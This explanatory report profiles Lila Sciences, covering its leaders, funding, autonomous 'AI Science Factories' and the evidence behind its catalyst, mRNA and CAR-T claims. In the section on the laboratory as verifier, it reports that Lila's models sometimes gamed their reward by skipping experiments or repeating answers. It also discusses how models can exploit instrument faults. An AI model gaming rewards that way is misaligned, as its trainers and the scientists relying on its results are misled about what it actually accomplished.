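# The leadership of Lila Sciences and its plan for "scientific superintelligence"

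## Who founded, runs and funds Lila

Lila Sciences, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, builds AI models and robotic laboratories where those models can run experiments. It works in the life sciences, chemistry and materials science. The venture firm Flagship Pioneering created the company in its own laboratories and announced it in March 2025.

Lila calls its goal "scientific superintelligence", by which it means AI that carries out every step of the scientific method, from forming a hypothesis to interpreting the result, better than humans can. According to Energy Connects' *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research*, Lila's chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, has suggested one rough test of whether the company has reached this goal. Teams of researchers would compete against Lila's AI, much as Garry Kasparov played IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997.

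### Autonomous laboratories

In an autonomous laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments that software chooses, with little human handling. To look for a better catalyst, for example, a model proposes a batch of metal mixtures, and software turns the list into instructions for the instruments. Robots then make and measure the samples, and the model uses the measurements to choose the next batch. Researchers call this cycle a closed loop, and pharmaphorum's *Scientific 'superintelligence' firm Lila launches with $200m* described Lila's plan in similar terms.

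Many others are doing this too. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reported on robots and AI that work around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. In *Lila Sciences*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, Nangia (2025) noted that companies such as Emerald Cloud Lab and Strateos have used robots for screening tests and cell cultures. In Nangia's judgment, nobody had by then shown a robotic system that could combine many kinds of test in one sequence, let alone one that worked across several sciences.

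Lila calls its large autonomous laboratories "AI Science Factories". They hold AI-controlled robotic instruments that run experiments continuously, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing*. In the third quarter of 2025, the company leased 235,500 square feet of laboratory space in Cambridge. Nangia said that in December 2025 Lila had a single factory, still in development, and hoped to expand to San Francisco and London. Scientists still had to supervise the machinery, so the phrase "fully autonomous labs" in the launch announcement described an aim.

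Von Maltzahn told Reuters that partners and startups using Lila's platform, rather than Lila itself, would take drugs through clinical trials and scale up energy technologies. Nangia lists three ways for the company to earn money: projects for large enterprises, access for outside startups, and new companies built on discoveries that Lila's AI makes. Newsroom America reported on December 1, 2026, that Amazon, a large partner, had committed up to $100 million to a materials programme that uses Lila's AI and robots.

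### Venture creation at Flagship

Flagship starts companies from its own ideas and with its own staff, a practice called venture creation, whereas most venture firms invest in founders who already have a company or at least a plan. According to the launch press release (Lila Sciences, 2025), Flagship has launched more than 100 ventures since 2000, including the vaccine maker Moderna, and managed $14 billion in July 2024.

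Flagship employees developed the idea for Lila inside the firm for years before the public heard of it. Flagship then led the seed round, Lila's first large fundraising, and outside investors joined. Flagship also has recruiters who staff its new companies. One of them, Mary Jacobs, helped more than 30 Flagship companies grow and now leads hiring at Lila, according to Lila Sciences' *Mary Jacobs*. Lila has since set up its own company-creation arm, Lila Origins. *Director / Senior Director of New Product Planning, Physical Science*, a Lila Sciences job advertisement, describes Lila Origins as a way to turn the platform's output into ventures and partnerships.

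Venture creation can give people roles at both the investment firm and the company it starts. Noubar Afeyan, Flagship's founder and head, is also Lila's co-founder and chairman. Von Maltzahn was a general partner at Flagship when the firm introduced him as Lila's chief executive. A board normally oversees the chief executive on behalf of shareholders, but Lila's chairman and chief executive both came from the shareholder that started the company. These ties probably helped Lila hire quickly and work for years without outside pressure, but they also make the board's independence hard to judge. The announcements of the seed round and the completed Series A, the next funding round, omit the size of Flagship's stake, the names of the other directors and investors' voting rights.

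### When Lila began, and with whom

The company's own statements give two starting dates. The launch press release dates the founding to 2023, as do Reuters and Flagship Pioneering's *Lila Sciences*. But in *Announcing Lila*, a letter published with the press release, von Maltzahn (2025) described "about three years" of work within Flagship's labs, which suggests a start in early 2022. In October 2025 he instead described two years in stealth before the launch.

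Nangia gives a likely explanation. Flagship had two AI projects, one in materials science and one in biology, and its leaders merged them in 2023 because the two teams had similar goals and wanted to recruit similar people. The three years would then include work on the separate projects, and 2023 would be the year of the merger. Neither Nangia nor von Maltzahn makes that connection outright, but it fits Flagship Pioneering's *Jake Feala*, which records that one founder joined Flagship only in October 2022. The whole founding group therefore cannot have been at work for three years by the launch.

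The list of founders is no more settled than the date. Nangia names seven:

- Geoffrey von Maltzahn, chief executive
- Noubar Afeyan, chairman
- Molly Gibson, who became president of Future Science
- Jake Feala, who led the autonomous platform
- Ben Kompa, who leads work on joining AI models to the laboratory
- Alexandra Sneider, head of corporate development
- Scott Robertson, chief commercial officer

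Six of the seven held posts at Flagship. Robertson, a former investment banker, came from Solugen, an enzyme engineering company. The geneticist George Church, Lila's best-known scientist, is not on the list, and the company introduced him as Chief Scientist without calling him a founder.

The launch press release described Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, a materials scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as "joining the company" in March 2025. Both Lila Sciences' *Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, PhD* and MIT DMSE's *AI-driven labs aim to accelerate materials discovery* (2025) now call him a co-founder. He may have advised the materials project before he took a formal post, or Lila may have given him the title later. The title alone is weak evidence of who had the idea for the company.

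### Von Maltzahn's earlier companies

Von Maltzahn trained as a chemical engineer and earned a doctorate in biomedical engineering and medical physics at MIT. He is a named inventor on more than 200 patents and patent applications. He has spent nearly all of his career as a founder at Flagship.

Geoffrey von Maltzahn was the founding chief executive of Generate:Biomedicines, which designs proteins with AI; Tessera Therapeutics, which works on genetic medicines; Quotient Therapeutics; and the agricultural company Indigo Ag, according to Lila Sciences' *Geoffrey von Maltzahn, PhD*. He also co-founded Sana Biotechnology, which engineers cells, and Seres Therapeutics, where he was founding chief technology officer, according to the Milken Institute's *Geoffrey von Maltzahn*. Generate, Sana and Seres now trade on the Nasdaq. Seres also obtained US Food and Drug Administration approval for a medicine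 made of live bacteria, the clearest case among the six companies of a product that reached patients.

Lila credits these companies with more than $10 billion in "public and private market capitalization". The figure is undated, and a company's market value can fall steeply after a good year. It also measures what investors would pay for the shares, which for a young biotechnology company depends mostly on hopes for products still in testing. Nangia counts ten companies that von Maltzahn co-founded before Lila, while Lila's profile names six. These accounts show that he can start companies, raise large sums and take businesses public, but they don't give a success rate because they leave out closures, layoffs and failed trials.

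### The senior team

Von Maltzahn's launch letter listed fifteen executives, including himself. Four of them had already worked together at Generate, which has combined machine learning with automated experiments since 2018. Von Maltzahn ran it at the start, Gibson was a co-founder and chief scientific officer, Feala led computational biology, and Andrew Beam was a co-founder and head of machine learning. They first tried this approach on proteins at Generate, and Lila extends it to other sciences.

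Beam became Lila's chief technology officer. He is an associate professor of epidemiology at Harvard and co-founded *NEJM AI*, a journal on AI in medicine, according to Lila Sciences' *Andrew Beam, PhD*. The other senior AI researcher is Kenneth Stanley, who created NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks, and led a team at OpenAI before joining Lila. His field is open-endedness, the study of searches that keep producing new things without a fixed goal, according to Lila Sciences' *Kenneth Stanley, PhD*. His theory of discovery has influenced the company's thinking.

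Church, a professor at Harvard Medical School with more than 700 papers, brings experience with large-scale biology. He helped develop modern DNA sequencing and a technique for making many changes to a genome in one automated process. It is less clear how much of his time he gives Lila. Lifespan Research Institute's *George Church on Building “Scientific Superintelligence”* describes the company as getting an unusual amount of his attention, but he has co-founded dozens of others. Dina (2026) reported in *Astromech raised $20mn at a $3.8bn valuation* that Church and the entrepreneur Ben Lamm raised $20 million in August 2026 for another AI biology company, Astromech, at a valuation of $3.8 billion.

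Lila hired Gómez-Bombarelli and John Gregoire to work on materials. Gómez-Bombarelli combines deep learning with physics-based simulation to predict which materials are worth making. Gregoire ran a programme at the California Institute of Technology that made and tested large numbers of materials, and he automated much of that work, according to Lila Sciences' *John Gregoire, PhD*. Chris Fussell, who has written about how teams work together, took charge of operations.

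Several of these people have since changed posts. The table sets the titles in the launch letter beside the latest ones on record.

| Person | March 2025 | Latest post on record |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey von Maltzahn | Chief executive | Same, October 2026 |
| George Church | Chief Scientist | Same, after the Series A closed in October 2025 |
| Andrew Beam | Chief technology officer | Same, December 2026 |
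| Kenneth Stanley | Senior vice president, open-endedness | Same, September 2026 |
| Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli | Chief scientific officer, materials | Chief scientific officer, physical sciences |
| John Gregoire | Senior vice president, materials sciences | Chief autonomous science officer |
| Molly Gibson | President, Future Science | Left that post by December 2025 |
| Jake Feala | Senior vice president, autonomous platform | Senior principal at Flagship |
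| Chris Fussell | President of operations | Unclear |

Two of the seven founders on Nangia's list have left their posts at Lila. Nangia calls Gibson the "former" president of Future Science but does not say when or why she left that post, or whether she kept another role. Feala has gone back to starting companies at Flagship, and his profile there describes his time at Lila in the past tense.

Fussell's position is uncertain. Lila now has a chief operating officer, and Exa's December list, *Lila Sciences Executives* (2026), leaves out Fussell, Gibson and Church. But absence from the list is weak evidence that someone has left, because the list is compiled by software, covers only ten people and also omits Stanley, who was still at Lila in September.

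Feala built the first autonomous platform for the life sciences, but the executive with "autonomous science" in his title is now Gregoire, a materials researcher. The change may reflect a growing interest in materials, or just who stayed. The company still has senior people in biology, such as Beam and Church.

Most of the newcomers have experience running large organisations or building machines. Jawad Ahsan, the chief operating and financial officer, was finance chief at Axon while its market value grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion, according to Lila Sciences' *Jawad Ahsan*. Julie Shah, the chief robotics officer, studies how people and robots work together. She also heads MIT's aeronautics department, according to Lila Sciences' *Julie Shah, PhD*. Raghav Kohli, the chief legal officer, spent more than seven years at the self-driving car company Waymo, according to Lila Sciences'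 *Raghav Kohli*. Exa also lists Joshua Roth, a former Amazon vice president, as head of software and systems.

### Funding and investors

Lila announced $200 million in seed money at its launch in March 2025. Flagship led the round, and the other investors included General Catalyst, ARK Venture Fund, the State of Michigan Retirement System and a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority.

Lila raised the first $235 million of its Series A in September 2025, at a valuation of about $1.23 billion. The investment firms Braidwell and Collective Global led the round. Daniel Adamson, Collective's co-founder, said that part of the appeal was Lila's ability to attract talent and the prospect of patents, and called the company "an IP factory par excellence". An extension in October added $115 million, bringing the Series A to $350 million, Lila's total funding to $550 million and its valuation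 to more than $1.3 billion. The valuation rose by about the amount of new money, so the October investors probably paid close to the September share price.

In June 2026 Lila was in talks to raise about $2 billion at a pre-money valuation (the company's agreed value before the new money) of about $8.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). That is more than six times the October figure from eight months earlier. The new money would bring the company's value to about $10.5 billion, and the new shares would make up roughly 19% of it. The sources were anonymous, and Lila declined to comment. Sacra's *Lila Sciences* described the terms as not final. By early December 2026 no report had been found that this Series B round had closed, so the $8.5 billion valuation remains under discussion, and $550 million is the last total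 that Lila has confirmed.

Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the AI industry depends on, became an investor through its venture arm, NVentures, in October 2025. In the talks of June 2026, the two anchor investors were Nvidia and the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), which invests for the state's public workers. Public pension money had already reached Lila through Michigan's retirement system and Collective Global, which California pension funds co-own. If the Series B closed on the reported terms, the retirement savings of public employees would depend on Lila much more than before.

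Another investor from October 2025 is IQT, short for In-Q-Tel, which Dakota's *Lila Sciences Raises $350M Series A* identifies as the CIA's venture fund. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, also a shareholder, is a sovereign wealth fund that invests on behalf of Abu Dhabi's government. Lila's announcements do not describe any special rights for either investor, or any limits on the information they receive.

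In Lila Sciences' *Announcing Lila's $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025), von Maltzahn wrote that the new investors believed in Lila's role in national security and American resilience, through new materials for computing, energy and infrastructure. The company has moved Chris O'Donnell, its first chief business officer, to a new post as head of government affairs. O'Donnell is a former Navy SEAL who served in the Pentagon and later invested in technology with both civilian and military uses, according to Lila Sciences' *Chris O'Donnell*. Massachusetts awarded Lila $1.9 million in tax incentives in June 2025 in return for a promise to add more than 100 life sciences jobs in the state.

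## Why Lila's leaders want AI to run its own experiments

Lila's leaders think AI needs more data than the internet contains. AI companies have trained language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, mostly on internet text, which covers only what people have already found out. In the launch letter, von Maltzahn granted that AI was "mastering existing knowledge" but wrote that "there is more in the universe than what is on the internet". In September 2025, Energy Connects quoted him as saying that anyone who trains only on public data eventually "hits a ceiling".

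A model trained on every paper about catalysts can suggest a new catalyst, but nobody knows if it works until someone makes and tests it. In Tech Brew's *Lila Sciences aims to build AI that thinks outside the box* (2025), Beam said that most hypotheses from a model trained only on the literature would be false. He thinks AI has to learn science by doing experiments.

Beam and Gómez-Bombarelli gave the fullest version of the argument in a July 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*. Beam called science an "infinite token generator" (tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process). He said Lila is "all in on the bitter lesson", the observation that general AI methods given more computing power and data tend to beat methods built on human expertise. AI companies have scaled up computing and internet text, and Lila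 wants to scale up experiments in the same way.

A better model could plan better experiments, and their results could improve the model further, so an early lead could keep growing. Von Maltzahn therefore told Brodsky, in *The scientific sprint*, that the winners would be the companies able to run the best real-world experiments "at the largest scale and fastest speed". According to *Superintelligence Startup Lila Science Scores $1.3 Billion Valuation*, the company expects leadership to depend on owning the largest automated laboratory, not just the biggest data centre. Von Maltzahn also told Brodsky that "something like 100% of science" would change hands within a decade.

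Lila puts flexibility ahead of the number of experiments it runs, so that its AI can run whichever experiment would teach it the most. Beam said that sequencing another human genome, for example, would teach a model very little, because any two genomes are nearly the same. A flexible laboratory is harder to build than one that repeats a single test quickly, and harder for outsiders to measure.

### The closed loop, step by step

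The loop starts with a goal, which people have usually supplied so far. In Lila's first five demonstration projects, scientists typed in a request, refined it and then worked with the AI through repeated rounds of experiments, according to *Lila Sciences Uses A.I. to Turbocharge Scientific Discovery* (2025). For a catalyst to make hydrogen from water, they asked for a material that was abundant or easy to produce, unlike iridium, the commercial standard. Once it has a goal, the model proposes a hypothesis, for example that a certain mixture of cheaper metals will waste little energy.

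The model then designs the experiment by writing a protocol and laying out the samples on a plate, usually one with 96 small wells. It can use other software, such as a program that predicts how a protein folds. Beam told Latent Space that the AI does not yet do fully open-ended experiments, though Lila is working towards that. Staff approved the AI's choices until about April 2026, when, according to Gómez-Bombarelli, its odder suggestions began to turn out surprisingly well. He said that people still step in when a suggestion is badly wrong.

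Software then sends the protocol to the instruments. Plates float between machines on magnetic tracks, and robot arms load them. Some instruments aren't connected to the tracks, so people carry samples to them. People also do small jobs that are awkward for robots, such as taking the cap off a test tube. Beam said that Lila automates a step only where that makes sense, and the model can issue instructions either way.

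The instruments measure the result and record conditions such as room humidity. A slow measurement holds up the whole loop. Researchers typically need about a day per sample to measure how much gas a porous material absorbs, for example. Gómez-Bombarelli's team instead measures a related property of 96 samples in about an hour, roughly 2,300 times the rate. Biological experiments are harder to speed up. Beam pointed out that nobody can speed up the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, and some of Lila's experiments take days or weeks.

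The model compares the measurements with its hypothesis and uses the difference to propose the next hypothesis. Beam prefers many quick rounds to one huge, noisy batch, at least in fields where the model is already competent. Lila also retrains the model on the records of finished runs, so an experiment on one project can affect later projects in other fields.

Having AI run its own experiments is not new in principle. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the full cycle to Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in experiments published in 2009. Lila adds a general model that works across several sciences and uses far more equipment.

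Lila's staff have described the human role in different ways. Huerta, Wang and colleagues (2026), who include two Lila researchers, write in their comment *The convergent laboratory* that AI agents at Lila drive "every part of the scientific method". But in the catalyst laboratory they imagine for the near future, people still edit the model's assumptions, interpret patterns and steer the work. From what Lila's staff have disclosed, the company's scientists still help to choose goals, handle samples and check results.

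### The laboratory as verifier

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. The model tries a problem many times, a scorer called the verifier rates each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier can be an answer key for a sum or a set of tests for a computer program. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that most reinforcement learning on language models has used problems with short answers that are easy to check.

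Few scientific questions come with an answer key, so Lila uses experimental results to score its model. If the model predicts that a catalyst will work, the laboratory makes it, and the measured performance becomes the reward. Lila Sciences' *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* describes the factories as "the world's largest verifier for science". The model can also use instruments partway through a problem, much as a chatbot might run a web search before it answers.

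Lila starts with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and often uses a model from Nvidia. It then trains the model further on what Beam described as 10 trillion tokens of "experimentally verified" reasoning. The tokens include the model's own written reasoning and its instructions to tools as well as laboratory feedback, so they do not represent 10 trillion measurements. According to Beam, the internet contains almost no records of reasoning followed by an experiment and its result.

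Training by reward has a known weakness called reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. Beam agreed with his interviewers that this was a serious concern in a physical laboratory. He said Lila's models had sometimes skipped the experiment and gone straight to an answer, or repeated the final answer over and over, and that this could earn a higher reward for reasons his team did not fully understand.

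Beam also called a model's written reasoning "an unreliable narrator" of the computation behind it. When nobody knows the right answer, the team has to decide how much to rely on that reasoning and how much to trust the experiment alone. The less it can rely on the reasoning, the more it depends on the quality of the measurement.

### What happens when the test is wrong

An example with invented numbers shows how much the measurement matters. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 candidate materials, of which 10 work. The test passes all 10, but it also passes 5% of the 990 failures, or about 50. About 50 of the laboratory's roughly 60 apparent successes are therefore false.

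A second, independent test of those 60 would again pass the 10 good ones, but only 2 or 3 of the 50 bad ones (5%). If half of the errors came from a lasting cause, such as a contaminated ingredient or a badly calibrated instrument, the repeat would not be independent, and those 25 bad candidates would pass again.

| Invented example | Truly work | False successes | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
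| After the first test | 10 | About 50 | 83% |
| After an independent repeat | 10 | 2 or 3 | 20% |
| After a repeat in which half of the errors recur | 10 | About 26 | 72% |

In training, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. If the errors are random, a working candidate gets a reward every time and a failing one gets it one time in twenty, so over many attempts the model still learns in the right direction, only more slowly. Systematic errors are worse. For example, some compounds glow by themselves and can pass a test that detects success by light. They would get the same reward as a real success, and more training would produce more of them. King writes that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world does not set out to deceive anyone. That is true, but a model trained hard against an imperfect instrument can still learn to exploit the instrument's faults.

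Gómez-Bombarelli told Latent Space that false positives are "fantastic" for the model. He meant cases where the model predicts a success and the laboratory correctly finds a failure, which is disappointing for a scientist but informative for the AI. The false successes in the example are different because the laboratory itself has missed the failures.

To catch errors, Lila records a great deal about its experiments and repeats them. Beam said staff could trace an odd result to something like the humidity that day, then rerun the experiment at the push of a button. This should catch random errors, but a rerun on the same instrument may repeat a systematic one. Gómez-Bombarelli said his team spends less and less time double-checking the AI's ideas. That saves effort when the ideas are good, but the team then relies more on measurements to catch mistakes.

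A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. The paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Gómez-Bombarelli said that the episode had changed expectations, and that AI science must now meet the same standard as any other science.

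### Stanley's case against fixed goals

A verifier can score an answer but not whether the question was worth asking, which is Kenneth Stanley's subject. In his 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, he argued that people seldom reach great discoveries by aiming at them, because the steps along the way often look nothing like the goal. For example, a robot in a maze that earns a reward only for getting closer to the exit may stay in a dead end beside it, because the real route first leads away. Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards the robot for reaching places it has not been before, and the robot may find the exit along the way.

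Stanley told Tech Brew that solving a given problem is largely separate from "having an interesting idea without knowing what the problem is". Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has a similar worry. Brodsky quotes his prediction that AI will provide "a country of yes-men on servers", good at answering known questions but unlikely to challenge accepted ideas the way Copernicus did.

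Stanley's distrust of fixed goals fits awkwardly with Lila's business. Beam said that a typical partner arrives with "a very well specified problem", pays for access to the platform and shares some of the proceeds if the work succeeds. Beam sees reinforcement learning and Stanley's work as different levels of the same system. Reinforcement learning answers the questions, and Stanley's team works on how a model could generate interesting ones.

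One reasonable way to reconcile them is that customers' goals may be modest enough to reach directly, while a company with many customers in different fields will collect results that no customer was looking for. Gómez-Bombarelli said, for instance, that what Lila's models had learned from drug chemistry carried over to porous materials for capturing carbon dioxide. A specialist company would probably have missed that connection.

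But someone has to give machine time to experiments that no customer ordered. Beam said that Lila accepts some waste, partly because an expert can't always tell a foolish suggestion from a brilliant one. He recalled that a specialist with 40 papers on catalysts had considered some of the AI's catalyst suggestions stupid, but they turned out to be among Lila's best. People had set the AI's goal, though, so the story is better evidence that AI can produce surprising answers than that it can produce new questions. Stanley said in 2025 that creativity was "not something that happens reliably right now" in AI. In July 2026 Beam expected his team to have something to show by the end of the year.

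### Stronger models or larger laboratories

The main rival view is that general models matter more than laboratories. If a strong enough model can reason its way to a good answer, it needs only a few experiments to confirm it, and any competent laboratory can run those. Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science unit until April 2026, argued in *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (2026) that models were beginning to solve problems beyond what people already knew. In December 2025 OpenAI described its work with US national laboratories, which use its models in facilities that OpenAI does not own. Ginkgo Bioworks, by contrast, owns the robots and lets scientists instruct them through other companies' general AI products, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*.

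The best evidence for this view comes from mathematics. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes AI methods that produce and score huge numbers of candidate solutions, and that have tightened the known bounds on decades-old open problems. This work required no wet laboratory. It shows that AI can go beyond existing knowledge, which weakens any claim that AI trained on human writing can only repeat what people have written.

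It is weaker evidence that science in general will go the same way. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply, so a model can try a huge number of ideas and keep the ones that pass. Zitnik contrasts this with biomedical research, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. On this reading, the results in mathematics support Lila's case because they show what AI can do when ideas can be checked cheaply.

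Huerta and colleagues see a different limit in chemistry, where they expect the difficulty to shift from producing data to combining knowledge from text, simulations and measurements. Both views could be right, because a chemist with a robotic laboratory may have more data than anyone can interpret while a biomedical researcher is still waiting for the next test.

Weil's career suggests that the two camps are moving closer together. In October 2026 he launched Warp Sciences, which is building an automated laboratory for drug chemistry (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). He said AI had not yet changed drug chemistry the way it had changed software and mathematics, because the field depends so much on experiments, and "the models need to see that data".

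There is therefore a fairly strong case that AI needs experiments, but a weaker one that an AI company must own the laboratory. Gómez-Bombarelli cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as a success built on experimental data where simulations had fallen short. But researchers around the world, not DeepMind, had run those experiments over decades and published the results.

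Lila's best argument for owning its laboratory is that published data leave out most failed experiments and the reasoning behind them, while its own laboratory records everything and can run whatever test the model needs next. Owning a laboratory could become less valuable as models improve. Beam said he hoped that within two years Lila would no longer have to measure how tightly molecules bind, because the model could predict it accurately. Gómez-Bombarelli suggested that with accurate enough simulations, Lila might not have needed a self-driving laboratory for materials.

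## What Lila's results show and what remains in doubt

Lila has announced discoveries in clean energy, carbon capture and medicine. Its most detailed evidence is in genetic medicine, for which it released figures in August 2026. It has disclosed much less about its materials. In nearly every case, Lila itself chose the comparison and took the measurements.

### Catalysts, sorbents and antibodies

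Producers make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. The usual catalyst, iridium, is one of the platinum-group metals, which are rare and expensive. Lila says its AI found catalysts that contain none of these metals.

According to secondary accounts of The New York Times's launch article, this took four months instead of a decade, with new compositions about every two weeks. The claimed speed-up is therefore thirtyfold. But at that pace, four months allows only eight or nine rounds of experiments, which a conventional team might manage in a year or two. If the speed-up is real, much of it must come from larger batches or better choices within each round.

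The speed-up also depends on what the decade refers to. Ten years is a plausible time for taking a catalyst from first idea to industrial use, but what Lila produced in four months was a laboratory candidate. If a conventional search for a similar candidate took two years, the speed-up would be sixfold, which would still be impressive.

An outside chemist would want to know what the catalyst is made of, how much energy it wastes and how long it lasts, since a hydrogen plant has to run for years. Within days of the launch, AIChE's *Lila Sciences' automated labs drive innovation in science* (2025), a news brief for chemical engineers, credited Lila's laboratories with a "cost-effective" catalyst but gave no figures for cost or performance. No independent test of the catalyst was publicly known by early December 2026.

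The evidence on sorbents, materials that capture carbon dioxide, is mostly about speed. Lila's fast test measures gas uptake only indirectly, so a promising material still has to pass the slower test. The material must also release the gas cheaply and survive many cycles of use. Lila's antibodies are at a similarly early stage. An antibody that binds its target may still be unsafe, ineffective or hard to manufacture.

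### Longer-lasting mRNA

Messenger RNA (mRNA) tells a cell which protein to make. Cells usually destroy it within minutes or hours, so a patient may need large or frequent doses of an mRNA medicine. Lila Sciences reported in *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026) that it had designed, made and tested more than 950,000 mRNA sequences in living cells, about 17 times as many as a year earlier.

A scientist gives the model a goal in plain language, such as extreme stability, and the model adjusts three parts of the molecule together. The region at the front affects how readily the cell starts to read the molecule. The middle encodes the protein. Most of a protein's building blocks can be encoded in more than one way, so the model can change this sequence without changing the protein. The region at the end affects how long the molecule survives. The number of possible combinations is enormous, so a laboratory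 that can test thousands at a time plausibly has an advantage.

Lila's main example is erythropoietin (EPO), a protein that stimulates the body to make red blood cells. Lila's mRNA produced as much EPO on day 15 as a benchmark mRNA did on day 2. This would mean that Lila's mRNA lasts seven and a half times as long only if both started at the same output and then declined at a steady rate.

Suppose the benchmark's output halves every day, so that by day 2 it has fallen to a quarter of its starting level. If Lila's mRNA started at the same level, it would need a half-life of 7.5 days to have that much output on day 15. If it started at twice the level, it would need a half-life of only 5 days. Either molecule would be useful in a medicine, but the second would be less stable and would owe part of its advantage to its higher initial output.

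Lila also directly measured the half-lives of its mRNA for EPO and five other proteins in a line of human liver cancer cells. It reported that for all six, its mRNA lasted substantially longer than the published sequences it used for comparison. Four of the proteins are of medical interest, and the other two are glowing proteins that researchers use as markers. This is Lila's strongest evidence on mRNA, because a lucky result with one protein would be unlikely to recur with five others.

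It is harder to tell how far ahead Lila is. The published summary of the Latent Space interview credits Lila with a tenfold improvement over Moderna's and Pfizer's designs for the regions at the two ends of the mRNA molecule, but does not specify what improved tenfold. Lila acknowledged that it could not compare its mRNA with drug companies' secret formulations, so a competitor may already have something as good. Lila's post includes charts but not the sequences, and the company says the mRNA data have not been independently peer reviewed.

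### The CAR-T result in primates

In CAR-T therapy, a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, receive a gene for a receptor that recognises cancer cells. Normally a manufacturer alters and multiplies the T cells outside the body before they are infused back into the patient. The in vivo version instead uses an injection to deliver mRNA for the receptor directly to T cells inside the body. AbbVie bought Capstan Therapeutics, a company in this field, for up to $2.1 billion. In the Latent Space summary, Capstan is the benchmark for Lila's work.

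According to Lila Sciences, von Maltzahn asked over the July 4 weekend in 2025 whether the company's long-lasting mRNA could improve CAR-T. Three scientists with no CAR-T experience took on the project. Within two weeks they had designed mRNA for a receptor that binds CD20, a protein on the surface of B cells. They packed it into fatty particles that target T cells and began testing it in cell culture. After tests in mice, they gave it intravenously to non-human primates. They presented the work at a gene therapy conference in Boston in 2026.

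The main measurement was the number of B cells left in the blood. B cells are immune cells that become cancerous in some leukaemias and lymphomas, and a therapy aimed at CD20 kills both healthy and cancerous ones. In Lila's study, B cells fell to nearly zero by day 4. Lila wrote that they stayed there through day 14, but its own chart shows them near zero only through day 7 and back at 45% of the starting level on day 14, so the effect was already wearing off. Lila's version still did much better on this measure than the benchmark, which left B cells at 146% of the starting level by day 14.

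Lila did not report how many animals it used, what doses they received or how much the results varied. These omissions matter a lot because primate studies are usually small. If the 45% is an average of three animals, all three could have been close to 45%, or two could have been at 10% and the third at 115%. In the second case, the therapy would have failed in one of the three.

Lila also ran the comparison itself. It is unclear whether the benchmark was Capstan's actual product or a version Lila made from published information, which might perform worse.

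Even a large and careful primate study could not show that the therapy works in patients. If the animals were healthy, as is usual in such studies, Lila measured the loss of normal B cells from the blood, not the shrinking of a tumour. Cancer cells can survive in lymph nodes or bone marrow, and some stop making CD20. Two weeks is also too short to reveal a relapse or a delayed side effect. CAR-T can cause dangerous inflammation, and only trials in people can show how often this version does.

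### What the six months leave out

Lila says the CAR-T project took less than six months and cost about a tenth of what conventional research would. The six months don't include the time Lila spent learning to make stable mRNA, and the cost estimate appears to leave out the hundreds of millions of dollars that investors have put into the platform. Leaving out the platform is reasonable if Lila uses it for many projects, but then the true saving depends on how many of them succeed.

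It is also unclear how much of the speed came from AI. The three scientists had robots, a large budget and published work from companies that had already shown in vivo CAR-T was possible. A fairer test would give a similar team the same equipment without Lila's model.

The number of designs also differs between accounts. Mentat's *Thirteen designs versus a few hundred thousand*, an unsigned web page, reports that Lila's chief executive told a private summit that the company had tested between 200,000 and 300,000 variants for a few million dollars. It also calls these variants "design rounds", which cannot be right if each round uses the results of the last. Two hundred thousand rounds in six months would be about 1,100 a day, and cells take days to respond. Lila probably tested many variants at once, in far fewer rounds.

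According to the Latent Space summary, the main bottleneck in AI for science is turning a promising result into something that a company can manufacture and regulators will approve, not discovery. Lila's CAR-T therapy has not reached that stage.

### Amazon Discovery Labs

Amazon applies a similar standard in Amazon Discovery Labs, the materials programme to which it committed up to $100 million in December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026), Amazon's researchers will use Lila's AI and robots on four problems:

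- more efficient cooling for data centres
- fuels for aircraft and heavy transport that emit less carbon
- packaging coatings that seal when heated
- tiny defects in materials that lead to errors in quantum computers

Amazon will count a material as a discovery only if it works in real use. A coolant, for example, must stay stable at the scale of a full data centre. This standard is stricter than any Lila has publicly applied to its catalysts, because many materials pass a laboratory test but prove too expensive, too fragile or impossible to make in bulk. Work on the four problems will probably progress at different speeds. Amazon can try a coating on its own packaging lines, whereas a new aviation fuel needs certification before airlines can use it.

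It is unclear how much of Amazon's money will go to Lila. Eastmoney's *亚马逊将向AI初创公司Lila Sciences支付高达1亿美元 用于使用其平台* (2026), a brief news item, reported that Amazon would pay Lila up to $100 million to use its platform. Newsroom America's summary of Amazon's announcement instead describes $100 million to speed up research across Amazon and doesn't give Lila's share, so the same budget could also cover Amazon's own staff and equipment. Lila also rents most of its computing from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, so some of what it earns will probably return to Amazon as cloud fees.

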